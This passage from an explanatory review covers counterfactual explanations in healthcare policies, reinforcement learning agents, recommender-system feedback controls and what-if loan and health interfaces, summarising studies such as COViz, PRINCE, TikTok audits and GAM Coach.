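The small improvements could also mean that the model cannot distinguish the themes' effects. It estimated probabilities for 55 combinations of severity and theme from the 73 patients' sessions, of which there were at most 1,460. Where data were scarce, the estimates relied on a starting assumption that was the same for every theme. Therapists also know more about a patient than the severity level when they choose a theme, so a theme they reserve for difficult weeks may look less effective than it is.

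For one patient, who had shown signs of recovery and then got worse, the estimated improvement was 9.5 percent. At the start of the decline, the method often replaced sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, for example by planning pleasant activities. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the trial thought this was sensible because people with severe symptoms find it very hard to work on their thoughts. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's view of one case. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not show the explanations to the patients' therapists, and they acknowledge that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on the causal model.

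### Hindsight is not a rule for the next case

An improvement in hindsight does not mean that anyone made a mistake. The policy can always repeat the original actions, so its average outcome is never worse than the real one. It also uses information about how the patient responded. Leaving an umbrella at home is reasonable when there is a 5 percent chance of rain, but after a shower, the best counterfactual action is to take it. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even actions chosen by an optimal policy can look suboptimal in retrospect, and that their results do not suggest malpractice.

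For the same reason, the therapist should not simply copy the changes for the next patient, whose luck will be different. The ordinary probabilities are a better guide for that patient. The explanations are more useful for choosing which cases and sessions to review more closely.

Oberst and Sontag used counterfactuals in this way to check a treatment policy before deployment. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had a program learn a new policy from the records. Two standard evaluation methods gave the new policy a higher score than the one that had produced the records, although the new policy was much worse. Averaging over counterfactuals gave a similarly optimistic result.

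In 10 percent of the individual cases, a patient had died, but the model predicted that they would most likely have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these cases and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. They had deliberately withheld glucose data from the model. In the records, patients whose other vital signs were normal often went home once treatment stopped, so the model predicted a quick discharge. A doctor could notice this error by reading the patient's full chart, but not from the average result alone.

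### Comparing an agent's route with another one

Operators of autonomous agents make similar comparisons. When the warehouse robot takes a long detour, its supervisor may wonder why the robot did not wait for the door to open. A preview of the robot's plan shows only the detour, so the software also has to simulate what would happen if it waited.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose a way to do this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In their example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

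The method first turns the user's suggestion into a policy. For every state and action, the agent already has a Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow. The method adds a bonus for the actions that the user named:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

The agent takes the action with the highest total, Q_f, which is the sum of the agent's own values, Q_t, and the bonus, Q_I. The bonus is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. At a distance of σ, 37 percent of the bonus remains, and at 2σ, only 2 percent. The agent therefore follows the user's route at first and gradually returns to its own policy. This suits a supervisor who wants to suggest a detour without planning the rest of the journey.

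Next, a world model simulates both policies. Other models translate the simulated states into terms the user will understand, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". The explanation can then list the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

The simplest version simulates only the most likely path, which can hide risks. If each step has a 5 percent chance of ending in a trap, the most likely ten-step path contains no traps, but the agent has about a 40 percent chance of falling into one. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could represent the full range of paths instead. This would be better for a supervisor worried about accidents.

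Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations and asked which ones helped them more. People preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The study did not test whether participants understood the agent better. The researchers point out that the reason for a single action may have been too obvious to need explaining in the study's simple grid.

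An explanation that lists only the differences is shorter, but people do not always find it easier to use. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared these explanations with complete descriptions of an agent's policy. Participants often preferred the complete descriptions, which were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size. A supervisor who knows only how two routes differ may still not know what the robot does on either route.

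### Watching both outcomes side by side

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows users a video of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once and then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. In a driving simulation, a red outline shows where the car would have gone, moving away from the actual car as the two paths separate.

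Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different priorities. For example, one prioritized driving in the right-hand lane, while another prioritized speed. Participants watched four scenes for each agent and judged which of two goals it prioritized more. Some saw only scenes of the agent driving. Others saw either COViz or a bar chart of the agent's expected reward from each goal, or both.

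The first experiment's analysis included 115 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation. On average, they answered 31 percent of questions correctly with the scenes alone, 42 percent with COViz, 45 percent with the bar chart and 64 percent with both. In a second experiment, 49 people used all three types of explanation and scored 40 percent with COViz, 48 percent with the bar chart and 63 percent with both. In both experiments, people scored significantly higher with the combination than with either explanation alone, while scores for COViz and the bar chart did not differ significantly.

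The two explanations seem to work well together because the video shows what would happen and the chart shows what the agent would gain. A car that changes lanes and ends up on the right could be pursuing either goal, and the video alone does not show which. The combination helped most with the agent whose behavior was ambiguous in this way.

The scores for the single explanations are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but their sample question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

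People also did not prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One participant called it too confusing. In the first experiment, the people who saw only the scenes scored worst but were the most satisfied, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

Another weakness of COViz is that a single different action often changes little, because the agent can undo it at the next step. When Amitai and colleagues first chose scenes in which the agent's values for the two actions differed most, the resulting paths were almost identical. They got more useful videos by choosing scenes in which the agent valued the two final situations very differently. They also suggest making the agent follow an alternative for several steps, as van der Waa and colleagues' method can. Users might want to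 choose the alternative themselves, since the agent's second choice may not be the one they had in mind.

### What the agent would have needed to see

A supervisor who wants the robot to do something else needs to know what to change, and simulating the other route does not show this. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) address this by adding a world model that runs backwards.

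An ordinary (forward) world model estimates P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The reverse world model estimates P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each earlier state given the action and the state that followed. Singh and colleagues train it on the same recordings as the forward model, but in reverse order.

Suppose a robot drives past a pallet that the user wanted it to pick up. The forward model predicts the state that would follow if the robot picked up the pallet. The reverse model uses that state and the action to generate an image of the situation in which the robot would have picked it up. If the image shows a pallet of a different colour, the user learns that the colour matters and can swap the pallet without needing to know how to retrain the robot.

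The reverse model learns which situations usually came before an action. It does not necessarily find the smallest change that would lead to that action. A developer should therefore run the agent's policy on the generated situation to check that the agent would choose the desired action. The generated image may also differ from the real scene in several ways, only one of which matters.

Singh and colleagues tested the images with 70 people in an online experiment. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game, or make it inefficiently, because somebody had changed its surroundings. The recipes included strange ingredients such as lava, so people could not rely on common sense. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image next to each snapshot, showing what the agent would have needed to see.

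For each of four scenarios, participants had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Someone who guessed at random would be right 1 time in 16 (about 6 percent).

| What somebody had done | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
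| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and the images did not make people take longer. In the scenario with the unnecessary object, only one of the 33 people without the images identified the cause, presumably because nobody expected such an object to matter. Users need the most help when an agent depends on something they would consider irrelevant, but almost three quarters of the people with the images also failed to identify the cause in this scenario.

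The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, training each one in a single unchanging kitchen so that it could not cope with changes. The generated images therefore largely showed how that kitchen used to look, and participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped them just as much, but no group received one. An agent trained in many different kitchens would not have one normal layout to show.

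The explanation group also reported less mental effort, greater satisfaction and more trust in the agent. The extra trust is a doubtful benefit, because the agent failed in every video. Knowing why it failed should make people more careful about where they use it.

Singh and colleagues hope that such explanations will help people control agents by changing the agents' surroundings, but they did not test this. Participants chose a cause from a list and never moved an object to see whether the agent then behaved as they wanted.

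### Beyond small simulated worlds

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) report that, until recently, researchers had applied counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning only to simple grids and Atari games. Gajcin and her colleagues wanted to explain self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour as conditions change. Their example is a simulated bike-sharing network in which an agent decides how many bikes to move between stations. It is based on New York's scheme but has only five stations.

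Each state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. For each of 100 important decisions, Gajcin and colleagues looked for a situation in which the agent would have decided differently. They compared GANterfactual-RL, which learns from recordings to generate altered situations, with three versions of RACCER, which search through situations that the system could actually reach. RACCER-Advance looks for future events that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind looks for changes in the past.

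| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible explanations | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER-HTS | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Every method found an explanation for 99 of the 100 decisions. The implausible explanations broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it could hold. An operator could discard these automatically, and might still prefer GANterfactual-RL when there is no time for a search.

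The number of changed features is a more serious problem for the operator. Even RACCER-HTS, which changed the fewest, altered about 12 of the 38 features on average, and RACCER-Advance altered about 22. An operator reading 22 differences will struggle to see which ones changed the decision. The test also accepted any different action, so an explanation could count as successful if the agent moved six bikes instead of seven, although an operator would probably ask why it chose that station at all. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

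Their search methods also need to return the system to an earlier state and try something else. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this ability to the simulation. Nobody can rewind a real bike network, so its operator would need a simulator that accurately predicts how customers will respond to moves the agent has never made.

Yang and colleagues face the same obstacle with robot arms. When a robot pushes a red block into a blue one, their model infers hidden properties such as mass and friction from how the blocks move. It then keeps these fixed and predicts what would have happened if the robot had picked up the red block instead. Using the same conditions for both actions also makes the comparison more precise, because random variation that affects both cancels out. If the outcomes of the two actions have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated difference falls to 1 − ρ times what it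 would be with separate simulations. With a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as many simulated pairs give the same precision.

To check such predictions, a researcher must see what both actions do in exactly the same situation. Yang and colleagues use a simulator for this. On a real table, the first push moves the blocks, and putting them back does not reproduce every detail of the contact. Data from real robots can still support predictions about average effects, but only if the records include everything that influenced both the robot's choices and the results, and the robot sometimes tried the alternatives.

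*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies, collected up to April 2025, from the wider field of systems that explain their own behaviour. Most of the approaches were still conceptual, few had been implemented in practice, and researchers had no agreed standard for evaluating them. An operator choosing between these methods today would therefore have to run their own trial, first testing whether the explanations help staff get the system to do what they want.

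## Showing how feedback changes a system that learns from its users

Pressing "dislike" changes the system that picks a listener's next songs, whereas shutting a door does not change a robot's policy. An explanation of the button therefore has to describe the updated model, which does not exist yet.

Recommender systems predict which items a person will like and show the ones with the best predictions. They learn from explicit feedback, such as ratings, corrections and stated interests, as well as from the implicit feedback of ordinary use. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, analyse a common type that represents every item and every user as a list of numbers, or vector. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

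predicted rating = q · p,

where q is the item's vector and p is the user's. When the user rates something, the system recalculates p as

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr.

Here r contains the user's ratings, the rows of Q are the vectors of the items they rated, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the p that best reproduces the ratings, while the constant λ keeps the numbers in p small when there are few ratings.

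### Why the effect of one click is hard to show

If a service used only this formula, it could calculate the effect of a click exactly. Large services are more complicated, and part of the effect comes later. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles the interests that Instagram users add to an editable list. A fast process finds matching videos at once and counts how many the user has seen, without altering the underlying model. The user's reactions to those videos then go into the model's ordinary training. A message such as "you will see more painting" describes the effect of the fast process, but nobody can yet say what effect the training will have, because that depends on how the user reacts.

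Services also combine signals. In another Meta system, which Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) present in *Shape Your Feed*, each post's final score is

score = α × match + (1 − α) × predicted engagement,

where "match" measures how well the post fits what the user asked for. Suppose α is 0.3 and the user has asked for cooking. A cooking post with a match of 0.9 and predicted engagement of 0.2 scores 0.41. A celebrity post with a match of 0.1 and predicted engagement of 0.7 scores 0.52 and comes first. The request did raise the cooking post's score, but the user sees no sign of it.

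The same "dislike" can also have a different effect next month if other listeners change their habits, because the item vectors in Q come from everyone's ratings. A complete explanation might reveal what other people did. If a shop tells a customer that it recommends a tent because someone she follows bought one, she may be able to guess who.

### Finding the past actions behind a recommendation

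*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) avoids this privacy problem by explaining recommendations only through the user's own actions. It finds the smallest set of past actions without which the system would have ranked a different item first.

It works with recommenders that store users, items and reviews as points in a network, with links for actions such as buying or rating. Imagine a walker who starts at the user and follows links at random, with a 15 percent chance at each step of jumping back to the user. The more often the walker visits an item, the higher its score. The method has four steps:

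1. Remove all the user's actions from the network. For each item the user acted on, calculate how often a walk from there reaches the current recommendation and each possible replacement.
2. Pick one replacement and subtract its figures from those of the current recommendation, action by action. The differences show how much each action favours the current recommendation.
3. Remove the action with the largest difference, then the next largest, until the replacement is ahead.
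4. Do the same for the other replacements and keep the shortest list of actions.

Suppose a listener has rated three albums highly, and all three count equally. The table shows invented figures for how strongly each one counts toward recommending three albums she has not heard.

| Album she rated | Live jazz | Film soundtrack | Folk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Jazz | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
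| Orchestral | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The service recommends the live jazz album. Her piano rating contributes the most to it, but it supports the soundtrack almost as much, and without it live jazz still wins by 0.30 to 0.25. If she removes the jazz rating instead, the soundtrack wins by 0.48 to 0.40. Folk could overtake live jazz only if she removed two ratings, so PRINCE reports the single jazz rating. (Removing a rating gives the others more weight, but this multiplies every album's score by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged.)

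This shortcut avoids checking every subset of a user's past actions, and 50 actions have about a quadrillion subsets. With replacements from the top five recommendations, the average explanation contained 3.4 actions on Amazon data and 1.7 on data from the book site Goodreads. Removing the biggest contributors first, as one might have done with the piano rating, required removing 4.6 and 2.2 actions. PRINCE took less than a millisecond per explanation if the scores were already stored, but about a minute on the Amazon data if it had to calculate them.

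In a survey of 500 crowd workers, 70 percent found explanations of this kind more useful than those that traced a path through other users and items. But the survey described the first kind as letting users control their recommendations, which probably raised that figure. When workers rated individual explanations for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 3, PRINCE's explanations averaged 1.91 and the path explanations averaged 1.78.

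Even with an explanation, a user may not know how to get better recommendations. In one example, a shop recommends a baby stroller to a customer because she gave a high rating to a storage box for baby things. Without that rating, it would have recommended a TV streaming device. The explanation identifies the cause but doesn't help her find a different stroller.

### Previewing the result of new feedback

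A service can show what a new rating would do by running the update on a copy of the user's record. It adds the proposed rating to the copy, recalculates the user's vector while keeping the item vectors fixed, and ranks the items again. Then it shows the user which recommendations would change. Microsoft's example of a photo-tagging app applies the same idea to a different kind of feedback.

For example, let the two numbers in each vector stand for acoustic and electronic music. A like counts as 1, a dislike as −1, and λ is 1. A listener has liked one purely acoustic song, (1, 0), so the formula gives her the vector (0.5, 0). She is now deciding how to rate a purely electronic song, (0, 1).

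| Her rating of the electronic song | Her vector | Acoustic album (1, 0.1) | Mixed album (0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Like | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Dislike | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.45 | 0 |

The acoustic album comes first unless she presses "like". The preview also shows her that a dislike would push the mixed album far down, although half of it is the kind of music she enjoys. She might leave the song unrated.

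The preview is exact only for the current model. Dean and colleagues keep the item vectors fixed because they study a single round of recommendations, but a real service will retrain on everyone's data and add new songs. The service could save a sample of its previews and compare them with what those users saw a day or a month later. This would show how long a preview stays accurate, and the service could state that period next to each preview.

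### Which items a user could ever reach

A preview covers one rating at a time. Dean and colleagues ask whether any ratings the user could give would bring up a particular item. They call an item reachable if the following problem has a solution:

minimise cost(r; rᵤ) subject to item i being among the recommendations for r,

where rᵤ contains the user's present ratings and r an altered set. They consider two kinds of change. Users can edit their old ratings, or they can keep those and react to a new batch of items. The share of unseen items that a user can reach is the user's amount of recourse, and the share of items that at least one user can reach is the system's availability.

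Finding these shares means working out which user vectors would put each item among the recommendations, then checking whether the user can produce such a vector by changing ratings. Some items would not be recommended for any user vector. Suppose a service recommends one album at a time, and three albums have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third album's predicted rating is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. The service will never recommend it to a listener who has heard neither of the others, whatever ratings that listener gives.

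Dean and colleagues tested models on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. With 16 numbers per film, they could confirm only about 60 percent of the films as available to users who had seen fewer than 100. The true share may be higher, because their quick test can miss available films. With 256 or 512 numbers per film, the confirmed share was about 99 percent. The unavailable films tended to have fewer and lower ratings, and if nobody sees them, they will not get the ratings that might make them available.

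Models with more numbers are also harder for users to control. If every item is available and ratings can take any value, 16 sufficiently different ratings guarantee that a user can reach every item in the smallest model, while the same guarantee takes 512 in the largest. When users could react to only five new films, they could reach more films with the smaller models. They could also reach slightly more after rating five random films than after rating the five with the highest predicted ratings, so a service that always shows its best guesses gives people less opportunity to correct it.

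Reachability, or whether a user's ratings could ever lead the system to recommend an item, is more useful to an auditor than to the user. Even if some combination of 30 ratings would bring up a film, users may never find that combination, and it might not reflect their real opinions. But if no combination works, the service should offer a search box instead of asking for more ratings.

### What people expect their feedback to do

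Users have their own theories about how these systems learn. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied these theories in *No Explainability without Accountability*, using two experiments with 180 recruits each. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's email and reviewed a model's labels for 20 messages, each classified as being about hockey or baseball. Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three words that had most influenced the model. A third could correct or confirm each label, another third suggested three important words per message, and the rest gave no feedback.

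The first experiment used a model that was right about 76 percent of the time. Explanations made people more frustrated, apparently because they showed how poor the model's reasoning was. Being able to give feedback made people less frustrated, and those who got explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated. The effects of explanations and feedback did not interact significantly, so feedback helped about as much with explanations as without them.

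When the model was right about 94 percent of the time, people were less frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected their frustration. But people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and feedback together. This seems sensible for email sorting, although sorting sports messages is much simpler than following a video feed.

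The results about learning are more worrying. In the first experiment, 47 percent of the people who had given no feedback expected the model to do better on the next set of emails, and 53 percent of them thought it would now correctly label a message it had previously mislabelled. Only 13 percent explained that the model had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that such programs "get better as they function and learn algorithms".

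People who did give feedback also misjudged its value. The researchers tested the feedback on the models only after the sessions. Corrected labels raised the weaker model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and suggested words raised it by 9.7. For the stronger model, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.4 points. Yet participants' average expectations of improvement were nearly the same in both experiments, at 5.2 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale. A preview could have shown participants working with the stronger model that their effort would make little difference.

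### Whether the controls on large services work

A "not interested" button is meant to change later recommendations, and outsiders can test whether it does. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this on TikTok with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, then made each new account behave differently.

In a test on TikTok, two accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the accounts that watched, 16 percent for those that skipped and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. The 4.75 percent was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no personalisation. The button works, but TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, where users may not find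 it.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced how much of the topic accounts got significantly more than skipping did. Some accounts later started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 tests, accounts that went from skipping back to watching got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in five tests among accounts that had used the button.

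Whether this is a failure depends on the user. Someone who has started cooking again may welcome the videos, but someone trying to stop gambling may have watched one in a weak moment. The system cannot distinguish these cases from viewing alone, so a useful explanation of the button would warn that watching another video on the topic may bring the topic back.

Real users have several interests and are less persistent than these accounts, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them. Such findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. It also found that TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some test scenarios.

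Companies can run larger experiments because they control the system. Xu and colleagues tested new feedback buttons on a Meta feed for several months. A language model wrote options for each post so that users could say what they disliked about it. People chose these options about three times as often as the standard ones. In one group, Meta added the buttons but did not connect them to the new ranking system. Clicks on the controls rose by 3.3 percent, which would have looked like a success on its own, but users did not dislike or dismiss significantly fewer posts. In the group with the full system, dislikes fell by 2.74 percent and dismissals by 1.7 percent.

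Instagram's interest list goes further by showing users what the system has inferred. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent of the displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected videos they had watched without being interested in the subject. Users can remove such entries or add their own, and Guo and colleagues report that later inferences do not overwrite these edits. This deals with one cause of the relapses seen on TikTok, at least for topics that users have put on the list.

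On average, users got a matching video on the same day for 79.6 percent of the interests they added. They would have seen some of those videos anyway, so Guo and colleagues measured the list's effect by switching off the parts of the system that respond to new interests for randomly chosen users. With all of them off, the share fell by 33.5 percentage points, so the list has a substantial effect but accounts for less than half of the 79.6 percent.

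The evidence on removing interests is harder to interpret. Compared with Instagram's existing filter, an improved filter made unwanted topics reappear 11.8 percent less often on the same day and 24 percent less often at 28 days. But Guo and colleagues do not report how often the topics still appeared, so a user who removes "reality TV" cannot tell from these percentages whether to expect one such video a day or one a month.

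There is even less evidence on how to ask people what they want. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes building a news recommender whose readers rate their interest in 14 topics. Its developers found no good evidence, for news or anything else, on which ways of asking work best.

### Forecasting the feed or steering the user

A service can use a message about feedback to inform people or to get them to do what it wants. TikTok's documentation, which Kaplan and colleagues quote, advises people who want to shape their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". This can work, since watching cooking videos did bring more of them. But for someone who wants less of a topic, the advice omits the most effective action in the audit and recommends more viewing, which also suits TikTok.

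An honest forecast would compare the user's options, including doing nothing: "If you like this song, about six of your next 20 will be jazz. If you don't, about three will." The listener can check this and may decide that three is enough. "Like songs to improve your recommendations" mentions only one option and implies that more feedback is always better. Many people would probably believe it, given how much improvement Smith-Renner's participants expected even when they gave no feedback.

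A service can make its own predictions come true, so an accurate forecast is not necessarily an honest one. If the service tells a listener that she is becoming a jazz fan and then fills her playlists with jazz, she will probably listen to more of it. This is a performative effect, like the one when a bank retrains its model on people who followed its advice. To separate the effect of the message from that of the playlists, the service could show the message to a random half of its listeners and give everyone the same recommendations. Any difference in listening between the two groups would then come from the message.

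Such a difference would not prove manipulation, since people who learn something useful should sometimes act on it. How the service chose the message matters more. If it tested several wordings, it was informing people if it kept the one that best helped them predict their recommendations, but steering them if it kept the one that produced the most listening, even if the message was true.

Meeting users' requests can conflict with increasing viewing time. On Instagram, users liked 11.55 percent of the videos that matched their stated interests and 9.9 percent of the others, but spent 10 percent less time on each matching video. These figures compare different videos, so they do not prove that letting users list their interests reduces viewing, but they suggest that a company that judges its controls by viewing time could discourage requests that its users are happy with.

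A company can also steer people by leaving out choices. As Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, but users cannot ask them for more posts from the accounts they follow. Even a perfect preview of every available setting would not help someone who wants more of those posts.

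## Giving users controls to ask what would happen

Instagram users can ask only for what the available settings cover. What-if interfaces are more open and show results immediately. The simplest let users change a model's inputs and see how the output changes. Others let users set limits and costs before a program searches for advice, compare saved plans, or ask follow-up questions in a conversation.

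### Editing the inputs by hand

Cappuccio, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *An Interactive Interface for Feature Space Navigation*, leave users to find for themselves which changes would alter the model's output. Their tool gives each input a slider, coloured to show the score the model would give at each position. In their example, the model rates a loan applicant as a bad credit risk. The applicant asks for a smaller loan, but the rating stays bad until the length of the loan is changed as well.

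The colours take little computing. With 20 inputs and ten positions on each slider, the program needs 200 predictions after each move, whereas covering every combination would take 10²⁰. But the colours show only the effect of changing one input at a time. Suppose a lender requires both a guarantor and two years in the same job. An applicant who has neither would see no improvement on either slider and might conclude that these inputs don't matter.

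Cappuccio and colleagues prefer manual editing because people know which changes are hard for them, whereas automatic methods usually apply the same measure of difficulty to everyone. But people who edit the inputs themselves also have to find a plan that works, and Cappuccio and colleagues have not yet tested whether users can do this.

A Microsoft design pattern for what-if interfaces recommends letting users change things they can realistically control, actions rather than failures to act, and the most recent event. The first recommendation is sound for anyone giving advice. The other two are more doubtful, because an applicant's best option may be to deal with something she has neglected for years, such as an old debt.

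The pattern also lists common problems. Users may not know what they can change, or they may change an input repeatedly without affecting the output. Microsoft suggests detecting these repeated failures and letting users give feedback about them. The interface can also recommend values that would produce the outcome the user wants, which combines manual editing with an automatic search.

### One applicant's session with GAM Coach

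Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, built a tool that works this way. It runs on a generalized additive model (GAM), which gives each input its own score and adds the scores up:

S = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + scores for some pairs of inputs.

Here β₀ is a constant, and the model approves the loan if S is at least zero. Each f is a table that the model learned from data, so its scores can rise and fall as the input increases. When a user drags a slider, the program only has to look up a new score, so a bar on the screen shows the new total immediately.

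Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary applicant called Eve, whose bank has rejected her application for a $15,000 loan. GAM Coach starts by showing her five plans. One would have her borrow only $9,000 and make two other changes. She doesn't want to give up $6,000, so she sets the acceptable range for the loan to $12,000 and above.

Eve and her partner are about to move into a flat they have just bought, but none of the five plans involves her housing. So she marks a change from renting to having a mortgage as "very easy". She also asks for plans with at most two changes and presses a button to get five new plans. In her favourite, she borrows about $200 less and has a mortgage.

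The search multiplies costs by Eve's difficulty ratings, which work like the personal weights described earlier, and skips anything she has ruled out. To produce several plans, the program finds the one with the lowest cost, excludes it and searches again.

Eve can save plans, compare them side by side and download a receipt for the ones she likes. The receipt records the time, her original data, the plans and a code computed from the model's weights that would change if the weights did. The bank digitally signs the receipt, so Eve can prove to others that it is genuine. But the signature only proves what the bank offered, so Eve still needs the bank to commit to honouring the plan if it changes its model.

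The session shows the value of asking, because the bank could not have known about the flat. It also shows a weakness that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their method treats inputs as independent, although using less of your available credit, for example, is likely to affect your credit score. In Eve's case, a new mortgage would add to her debts, so if the model takes debts into account, she could follow the plan and still be rejected.

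### What 41 people did with the tool

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people online and analysed data from the 41 who correctly answered at least half of a short quiz about the tool. Participants pretended to be rejected applicants and used GAM Coach until they found at least one plan they liked. This typically took three rounds of five plans and an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds.

Thirty-three of the 41 participants chose plans that reflected their own settings, while eight chose from the first five plans. Participants also disagreed about what was easy to change. Six of the chosen plans had a setting that made the loan amount "very easy" to change and nine had one that made it "impossible", so no single cost function could suit both groups.

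The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much the settings helped. People who asked for new plans also saw more plans, and some might have found one they liked among ten additional generic plans. A fairer test would give another group the same number of plans without letting them set preferences.

Thirty-two people also tried out hypothetical values, although the task did not require it. Only 39 of the 99 inputs they explored were part of the plan on the screen, so people often wanted to know about things the program had not suggested. They went on to set preferences for about half of the inputs they had explored, compared with 14 percent of the others. Exploring may have helped them decide, or they may have explored the inputs they already cared about.

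Seven people reported advice that made no sense to them. One plan was for a participant to borrow $13 more, while another was to borrow $1,613 less. Another participant couldn't understand why the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvements. These discoveries can help a bank correct its model, but they leave the applicant unsure whether to trust the plan.

### What a language model can add

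Sliders suit people who know what the inputs mean. One participant in the GAM Coach study still didn't understand "credit utilization" after reading the explanation. In a conversation, people can ask what a term means, or say that a suggestion is impractical and ask for another.

Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot for people at risk of heart disease. Its language model, GPT-4 Turbo, can call other programs, including a separate model that predicts heart risk. When a patient asks how to lower the risk, the chatbot runs DiCE, which searches for varied counterfactuals, and allows it to change only factors that patients can influence. The chatbot then turns the result into steps and gives a reason for each. Patients can also adjust their health measures on charts next to the chat and watch the predicted risk change.

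Thirty-four people tried it in the role of a patient, 14 of whom had little or no experience with chatbots. Twenty-eight correctly identified the reasons for a patient's predicted risk, 32 found ways to reduce it, and 30 worked out the effect of a specific change. Each task took about two or three minutes. Everyone used the same system, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse with ordinary counterfactuals and no chatbot.

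The experienced users scored significantly higher than the novices, by about 19 percent. They also asked more follow-up questions, and 65 percent used the charts to check the advice, compared with 29 percent of the novices. Novices trusted the chatbot slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices rely on the chatbot too much, though the study did not measure this directly.

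Suggested opening questions did little to help. Participants in a small early study had asked for them, but only four of the 34 people used them. Chatbot designers therefore cannot count on such prompts to get novices to question a chatbot's advice.

### Fluent advice and checked advice

A chatbot's answer can combine claims from several sources. Suppose a risk model records only whether a patient exercises. DiCE finds that changing "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, and the chatbot recommends a 30-minute walk five days a week. The predicted reduction comes from the risk model, but the language model added the 30 minutes and the five days. The patient reads all of this in one confident sentence and cannot tell which model each part came from.

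If she then says that her knees hurt, the chatbot might suggest swimming. The risk model's input would still be "yes", so the predicted reduction stays the same. But if the chatbot suggests eating less salt and the model has no input for diet, the model can't predict the effect of that advice. The advice may still be good, but only medical evidence can show that.

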